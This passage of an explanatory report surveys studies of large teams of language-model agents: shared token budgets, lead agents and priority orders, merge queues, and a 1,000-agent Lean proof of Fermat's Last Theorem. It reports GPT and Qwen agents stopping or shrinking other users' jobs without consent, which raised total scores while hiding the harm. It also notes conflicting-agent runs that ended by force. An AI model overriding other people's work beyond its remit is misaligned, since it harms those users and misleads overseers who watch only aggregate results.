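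The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, often after the agents left written explanations of their conflicting orders. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours. In terms of the Bath lists, each agent started without knowing its contacts' goals, and the conflict lasted until the agents worked those goals out.

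Two agents can spoil each other's work without any hostility. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tests agents that each have one requirement for the same program. On examples where the requirements conflicted, a single agent given both requirements and the tests succeeded 98 per cent of the time, while two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Much of the gap disappeared when the second agent started from the first one's finished code, and this used a similar number of text tokens. Taking turns is practical for two agents, but a thousand could not wait for one another to finish.

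Anthropic also tested whether a shared goal and a named leader were enough. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One version of the prompt only told them to form teams, a second listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Agents using different models combined their work differently. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most were never accepted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on one another's files and got the changes accepted.

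Groups without a leader do better when agents' jobs don't depend on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and share what they found on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents had to stay within each project's core code, where the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the main benefit of letting agents choose where to look was that they covered different places.

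### Different users, one budget

In many organisations, agents acting for different people will draw on the same reserve. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios of this kind in four environments:

- **Computing budget:** agents for 4 to 16 researchers share one night's supply of text tokens.
- **Merge queue:** four agents each try to get a correction into a shared codebase before a release closes.
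- **Clinic:** 17 to 52 agents try to book urgent patients into a full calendar.
- **Personal assistant:** agents for 4 to 16 people fill one food order or make one booking together.

A single agent that served all the users generally did better than a team. With the computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12 per cent and the single agent 32 per cent. Teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

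In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million text tokens, but their jobs need 288 million in total. All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent steps in, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when every job is only about a third done. If the agents cancel enough work early on, the budget covers all 40 tests for an important launch review (72 million tokens) and five of the ten experiments for a research paper (27 million).

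A dashboard shows every agent the remaining budget and everyone's jobs, but not how much each job matters, which each user has explained only to their own agent. As with the ten vehicles and three spare batteries, the agents can know how much is left without knowing who should give way.

Agents in larger teams were less likely to act. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, and the share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause, but the drop is steep in models from two companies.

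GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the total score would miss the harm to individual users.

### What a leader and a priority order changed

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the computing-budget teams. This raised the score at every team size, whether the lead agent was the only one able to change jobs or could only give advice. When they also told it to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. That comparison favors the lead agent, because they told it to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the single agent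 only to do its best for everyone.

Results for the merge queue were less favourable. In its hardest scenario, four corrections needed 130 minutes of testing but only 105 minutes were available, so at least one had to miss the release. The table shows how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent for all four users | 79% | 79% |
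| Team without a leader | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead agent but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order of priority, no leader | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order and to drop the last correction, no leader | 83% | 95% |
| Lead agent and team told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, with the lead agent dropping the last correction at once | 95% | 96% |

Several of these figures come from only four or five runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but the overall pattern is still informative. Adding a leader without guidance made things worse. With Opus 5, even a leader that knew the order of priority did badly until its instructions required it to cut something. Opus 5 agents needed only the order of priority, while Sonnet 5 agents did much better when also told to drop the last correction.

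The single agent did fairly well without an official order because it read all four users' messages and could compare what was at stake. Across the three merge-queue scenarios, it merged the more valuable correction first in at least 97 per cent of pairs. The teams did so in 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, compared with about half if corrections were merged at random.

Agents in the clinic seldom failed for lack of communication. Opus 5 teams booked 81 per cent of patients successfully when they could not message one another and 70 per cent when they could, with shared patient notes available in both cases. Three plain instructions raised the teams' success to 95 per cent: book urgent patients today instead of offering an alternative, act on information relayed by a relative, and finish the booking before the call ends. A single agent working from the original instructions reached 84 per cent.

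The personal-assistant teams had a simpler problem. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Teammates nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before the message had entered its context. Letting only a lead agent place the order didn't help, because a leader can't act on a message it hasn't read. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, the team kept the request in 47 per cent of them with a lead agent, 46 per cent with no change, and 73 per cent when software refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages. A check of this kind adds almost no overhead.

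### Telling agents what is left

An agent's own reserve should be the easiest of the three levels of resource to track, but language-model agents often ignore it unless software keeps reminding them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied single agents that search the web with a limit on uses of each tool. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 searches barely changed the average number a Gemini-2.5-Pro agent made (13.8 and 14.2). The agent stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck, rather than because it had run out of searches.

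The researchers then showed the agent, after every tool call, how much of each allowance it had used and how much remained. With a limit of ten uses per tool, accuracy rose from 10.3 to 12.8 per cent. This was about the same as the 12.6 per cent the agent had achieved with a limit of 100 and no counter, but it cost 31 per cent less. Accuracy also rose for two other models and on two other sets of questions, though usually by one to three points. Because the agent also received brief advice on how to behave when the budget was high or low, the counter may not account for all of the improvement.

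These agents worked alone, each with an allowance that no one else could spend. The teams with a shared computing budget could see how much remained and still wasted it, so a counter showing the remaining budget seems useful mainly when the budget belongs to a single agent.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a team gathers and exchanges resources in a survival game called ALEM. Three agents mine, build and fight. Each can see its teammates' health, specialities and requests for resources, and can hand over materials. Agents can work outside their specialities, but at the hardest setting they succeed only one time in ten at tasks that the right teammate would complete on the first attempt.

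GPT-5.4 agents made the most trades, about 49 per run compared with 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But at the hardest setting they earned only 4 per cent of the available coordination rewards, while the Gemini agents earned 17.5 per cent. Most of these rewards required two or three agents to act on the same target at the same moment or in quick succession, rather than to hand over materials. Agents used messages to agree on who would act and when, and the display of health and requests did not replace this. When the researchers removed messages, the Gemini team's coordination score fell to 5.3 per cent, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6.

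The assignment of roles also mattered. A mixed team with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the warrior earned 5.0 per cent of the coordination rewards, while the same three models earned 8.6 per cent when they swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. This was only one team over ten runs, so the result suggests that roles should fit the models but doesn't establish how much that helps.

### Why the results on hierarchy differ

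Studies disagree about lead agents in large part because their tasks differ. Using the same models and arrangement for both tasks, Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent nearly doubled success in financial analysis but halved it in crafting. Paliskara and colleagues likewise found that a lead agent helped Opus 5 agents share a computing budget but not place a food order. Lead agents help when the work splits into parts that require little communication between agents, or when someone has to choose which work to drop.

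The studies also use "leader" to mean different things. In the programming experiment, the leader was in effect the researchers, who knew every dependency, while in the game-building groups it was an agent with a title and no special information. The merge-queue results suggest that giving an agent the title helps little, and can even do harm, unless the agent also has a basis for ranking the work and instructions to act on it.

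How much instruction a team needs, and whether it does better than a single agent, also depend on the model. Opus 5 agents could manage with a list of priorities and no leader, while Sonnet 5 agents needed firmer instructions. The weakest models in TeamBench did worse in teams than alone, mainly because they made errors in using tools or ran out of room for text. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found much the same at the Technical University of Munich. Their teams of three, five and seven agents, each with its own role, did better than a single agent only if the model was capable enough.

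GPT-5-mini did best with five agents in that study. The tasks came from the same command-line benchmark on which Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent lowered success. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Munich teams' costs grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, whereas Kim's teams had to share one agent's budget. Kim's group also used only 20 of the benchmark's tasks, so its estimate is rough.

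Team size is the hardest of the three explanations to judge. Kim and colleagues found that performance with the weaker Gemini-2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents and then declined, while peer teams of the stronger Gemini-2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. In the game-building groups, the share of changes that were accepted fell steeply between 10 and 80 agents for the older models but much less for the newer ones. Adding agents therefore harms some teams, but the size at which the harm begins depends on the model. None of these experiments compares one layer of managers with two or three, so a designer of a team of 1,111 has to choose the number of layers by calculating messages and delays.

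## Reports from runs with about a thousand agents

In November 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of 1,000 language-model agents, nearly as large as the rescue team of 1,111. The agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check every step. Dozens of agents had done the same job in August, which allows a rough comparison, but they used a different shared record and had some human direction.

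Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Both teams wrote their versions in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Outsiders can therefore check the finished proof, but not the developer's account of the teamwork. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, called the first team's proof complete in a Xena blog post, *FLT* (2026).

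### A graph of statements

In the first attempts, which failed, agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, according to Anthropic. Only about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. The agents finished 11 days later, having proved about 30,300 theorems and written 13 million lines. People occasionally told them which part to do next but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

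Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe how the platform divides a proof. Every statement has its own entry in a shared graph. An agent that finds a statement too hard can prove it on the assumption that certain smaller statements are true, and other agents can then work on those. The platform applies one rule:

a statement is proved once it has an accepted proof that relies only on proved statements

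Suppose statement T relies on A, B and C, and B relies on D and E. Agents have proved A, C and D. An agent looking for work searches the graph for pieces that are ready and finds only E. It can prove E without reading T or finding out who proved D. Once the platform accepts the proof of E, it marks B as proved and then T. On the last evening of the real run, one accepted proof set off a chain of such updates that reached Fermat's Last Theorem within seconds.

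Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans are similar, since most members only need to believe that someone has a workable recipe for each part. In Prove2Me, an agent doesn't have to trust its teammates about the finished parts, because Lean has checked them.

Nobody can edit a statement or its proof after submission, which limits the harm from outdated information. An agent with an outdated view of the graph may work on a statement that someone has since proved or disproved, or that the team no longer needs, but it won't rely on a proof that has since disappeared. By contrast, a vehicle with an outdated battery reading may rely on charge that is gone.

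The failed attempts are the closest thing to a comparison group in either report. They are good evidence that the platform as a whole helped, but weaker evidence that the graph itself did, because the switch also brought faster compilation and a search tool.

### Current facts and poor forecasts

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. On the fifth evening, the platform marked a major theorem as proved at 9:40. About three minutes later, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another. At the end of the run, one agent still had the final theorem listed as open three minutes after it had closed. The agent noticed that a newer reading contradicted this and decided to query the platform again before drawing a conclusion.

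The agents were much worse at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of that major theorem, which they finished the same evening. Later, one agent took two hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that another had estimated would take weeks. Other estimates were too low. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another realised that it depended on a result the project had estimated would take months. In Endsley's terms, these agents were better at perceiving than at projecting. A lead agent that assigned helpers based on these estimates would put too many on some parts and too few on others.

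An up-to-date record can also be wrong. Agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the last morning, a reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing that one case held. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma.

Claude chose most of the excerpts, generally from important or striking moments. They show that old readings and bad estimates occurred, but not how often.

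### Duplicated work

Prove2Me has several defences against duplicated work. Agents must search for an existing statement before adding one, and the search covers a plain-language description of each entry. People also choose each project's milestones so that agents don't state the same lemma in several incompatible ways.

The first Fermat proof still contains a lot of repetition. Anthropic's timeline includes an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run. By Claude's count, around 40 per cent of the theorem statements in the proof's files exactly duplicate statements in other files. About a fifth of all lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

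The likely reason is that the graph listed only a small part of what the agents had proved. It held 29,511 of the theorems in the final proof, but the files behind them contained about 533,000 supporting lemmas, or 18 for each theorem. Agents could easily search the graph's entries, but these didn't include the lemmas inside other agents' files. The figures don't distinguish lemmas agents copied from lemmas they proved again. Copying takes little work by comparison, so the share of wasted work may be well below two-fifths.

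Some of this repetition comes from letting agents work independently. If all the theorems are in one tightly connected collection of files, a change to one file forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues report that large teams using this arrangement ended up waiting in a single queue to merge their work. Separate files avoid the queue but make it easier to write the same lemma twice.

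### One lead and 999 helpers

For the second run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) removed both Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance. The only structure they imposed was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. They told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

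The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

A helper held very little of the whole picture at the start and had to get the rest from several places.

| What a helper needed to know | Where it could find this |
|---|---|
| Its manager | Its prompt, which told it to take work from the lead |
| The team's goal | A list of 60 statements: the theorem and 59 milestones |
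| Its own task | The lead's assignment, or a claim in the database |
| Open tasks | The database |
| Others' results | 47 lemmas from the first run, then the database's log and the shared code repository |
| Time left | The lead, which received 19 automatic reminders during the run |

In terms of the Bath lists, a helper had one manager, no subordinates and no assigned contacts among the other 998 helpers. The database made up for the missing contacts, because a helper could use another's notes without knowing in advance who had written them. As with any shared record, though, the helper had to think to look there. Time was harder for helpers to track because the reminders, which arrived every hour and a half on average, went to the lead. A helper deciding whether to start a long proof would depend on the lead to pass them on.

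With 999 direct subordinates, the lead could easily become a bottleneck. If it needed ten seconds per message, like the manager in the earlier gatekeeper example, answering one question from each helper would take 2.8 hours, almost a tenth of the run. Helpers that can claim a task without asking avoid this queue. The finished proof is no evidence that the lead coped well, since the team could have succeeded even if many helpers waited for hours or worked without its guidance.

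A database can keep two helpers from claiming the same task, as a shared record of claims would for the vehicles' spare batteries, but only if both try to claim the same entry. With 999 helpers and 60 statements, there were about 17 helpers per statement, so unless most were idle, they must have been working on smaller pieces that the agents defined during the run. Two helpers could describe the same missing lemma in different words, enter it as two tasks and each make a valid claim.

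The shorter proof is consistent with less duplication than in August, but it is only indirect evidence. The second team used a different model and started with lemmas the first team had already proved, and either difference could have shortened the proof.

### A hundred agents on one machine

In the November run, every agent had its own small virtual machine. Martin and colleagues had also tried running a whole team on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. They had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out.

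This can happen even when every agent has correct information. In an example with invented numbers, a machine has 512 gigabytes of memory, and each of 100 agents uses 3 gigabytes while thinking and another 9 while compiling a proof. With no one compiling, 212 gigabytes are free, enough for 23 agents to compile at once. If 30 agents check at the same moment, each correctly sees enough free memory to compile. All 30 start, and the machine runs out. This is the same problem as with the ten vehicles and three batteries, but here the failure can also stop the 70 agents that weren't compiling.

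Giving each agent its own machine solves the problem because no other agent can use its memory. Each agent then has less to track. The drawback is unused capacity. In the same example, 1,000 machines with 12 gigabytes each need 12,000 gigabytes in total, while a perfectly managed common pool would need 3,900 if only a tenth of the agents compile at any time. Paying for three times the memory may still be cheaper than losing half the runs.

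The crashes are fairly strong evidence that shared computing resources can limit a team well before it reaches a thousand agents. They don't show that the agents were unaware of the load, because a machine that is too small for the load will fail however well its users track it.

### Teams that organised themselves

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Giles Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how agents at the software consultancy Thoughtworks began to use their plans as a shared record, though no one had designed the plans for that purpose. Ten engineers spent four days in Barcelona building a practice system for airlines to use when flights are disrupted. They had their agents write plans linked to numbered sections of one specification and store the plans with the code. To catch faults early, they also told the agents to submit their changes to the shared repository very often. Each submission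 included the latest version of the plan, so agents could follow one another's progress.

One agent was writing a component to check whether recovery plans were valid, and another was writing the search for such plans, which depended on the checker. When the first agent marked a line of its own work plan as in progress, the second left that line alone. When the first finished, the second could see that it could go ahead and could read notes on how the line worked. The engineers then began to use this visibility deliberately, for example by telling an agent to watch for a colleague's cost model and connect to it when it arrived.

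The frequent submissions overloaded the automatic build system, so the engineers told agents to submit only larger, finished pieces, which also cut off the steady flow of progress reports. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping such reports separate from the code, as the November team did with its database. This is a single account of a practice exercise, and he doubts he could reliably get agents to do it again, but it is a clear example of how a change made for one resource can reduce awareness of everything else.

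A much larger group, of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, also organised itself without an appointed lead, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One agent became a coordinator and issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere between about 17 and 48 per cent. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

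### Team size, model and starting material

The second Fermat team finished about nine times as fast as the first. If "dozens" meant 50 agents, the team had grown twentyfold, so each agent contributed less to the speed than before. The two runs are not directly comparable, though, because the second team was given more to start with. The August team began with a one-line goal and existing libraries of mathematics. The November team also received 59 milestones, the definitions they needed and the 47 lemmas. Choosing good milestones is a large part of dividing a proof, so the November lead agent had an easier task than one starting from nothing. Martin and colleagues call the run a "toy experiment".

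The model had changed too. The August agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the November agents ran on an early version of Fable 5.2. The second run shows that a team can manage without the graph if it has a capable model, a general database and a good list of milestones, but not which of these mattered most. To find out, someone would have to give teams with different records the same model and starting material, and repeat each run several times.

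Smaller projects are another reason not to attribute success to the number of agents. Chen and colleagues compare an earlier project, which used 30,000 agent runs over seven days to formalise a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, with six agents on Prove2Me that produced 151,000 lines from a different textbook in 13 days. The models also differed, and the researchers say that these cases are not a controlled experiment. Still, six agents with newer models and a good record evidently can do a job of roughly that size.

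Most of these accounts also come from people with a stake in the result. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the first proof possible. Peng helped design the platform, started the first Fermat project and co-wrote the report on the second with four others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the same day as that report, lists the proof among the new models' achievements. Anthropic also published its failed attempts and the crashes at 100 agents, which makes its account more believable. But one success at 1,000 agents doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.

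Formal proofs also suit large teams unusually well. Martin and colleagues chose the task partly because agents can split it up, and the controlled experiments on hierarchy found that lead agents help most with such tasks. Lean can also immediately check whether an agent's piece is correct, and a correct piece stays correct whatever the other 999 agents do. A sub-manager in the rescue team can't check a field vehicle's report that a strip is clear in this way, and a report that was true can become false after an aftershock.
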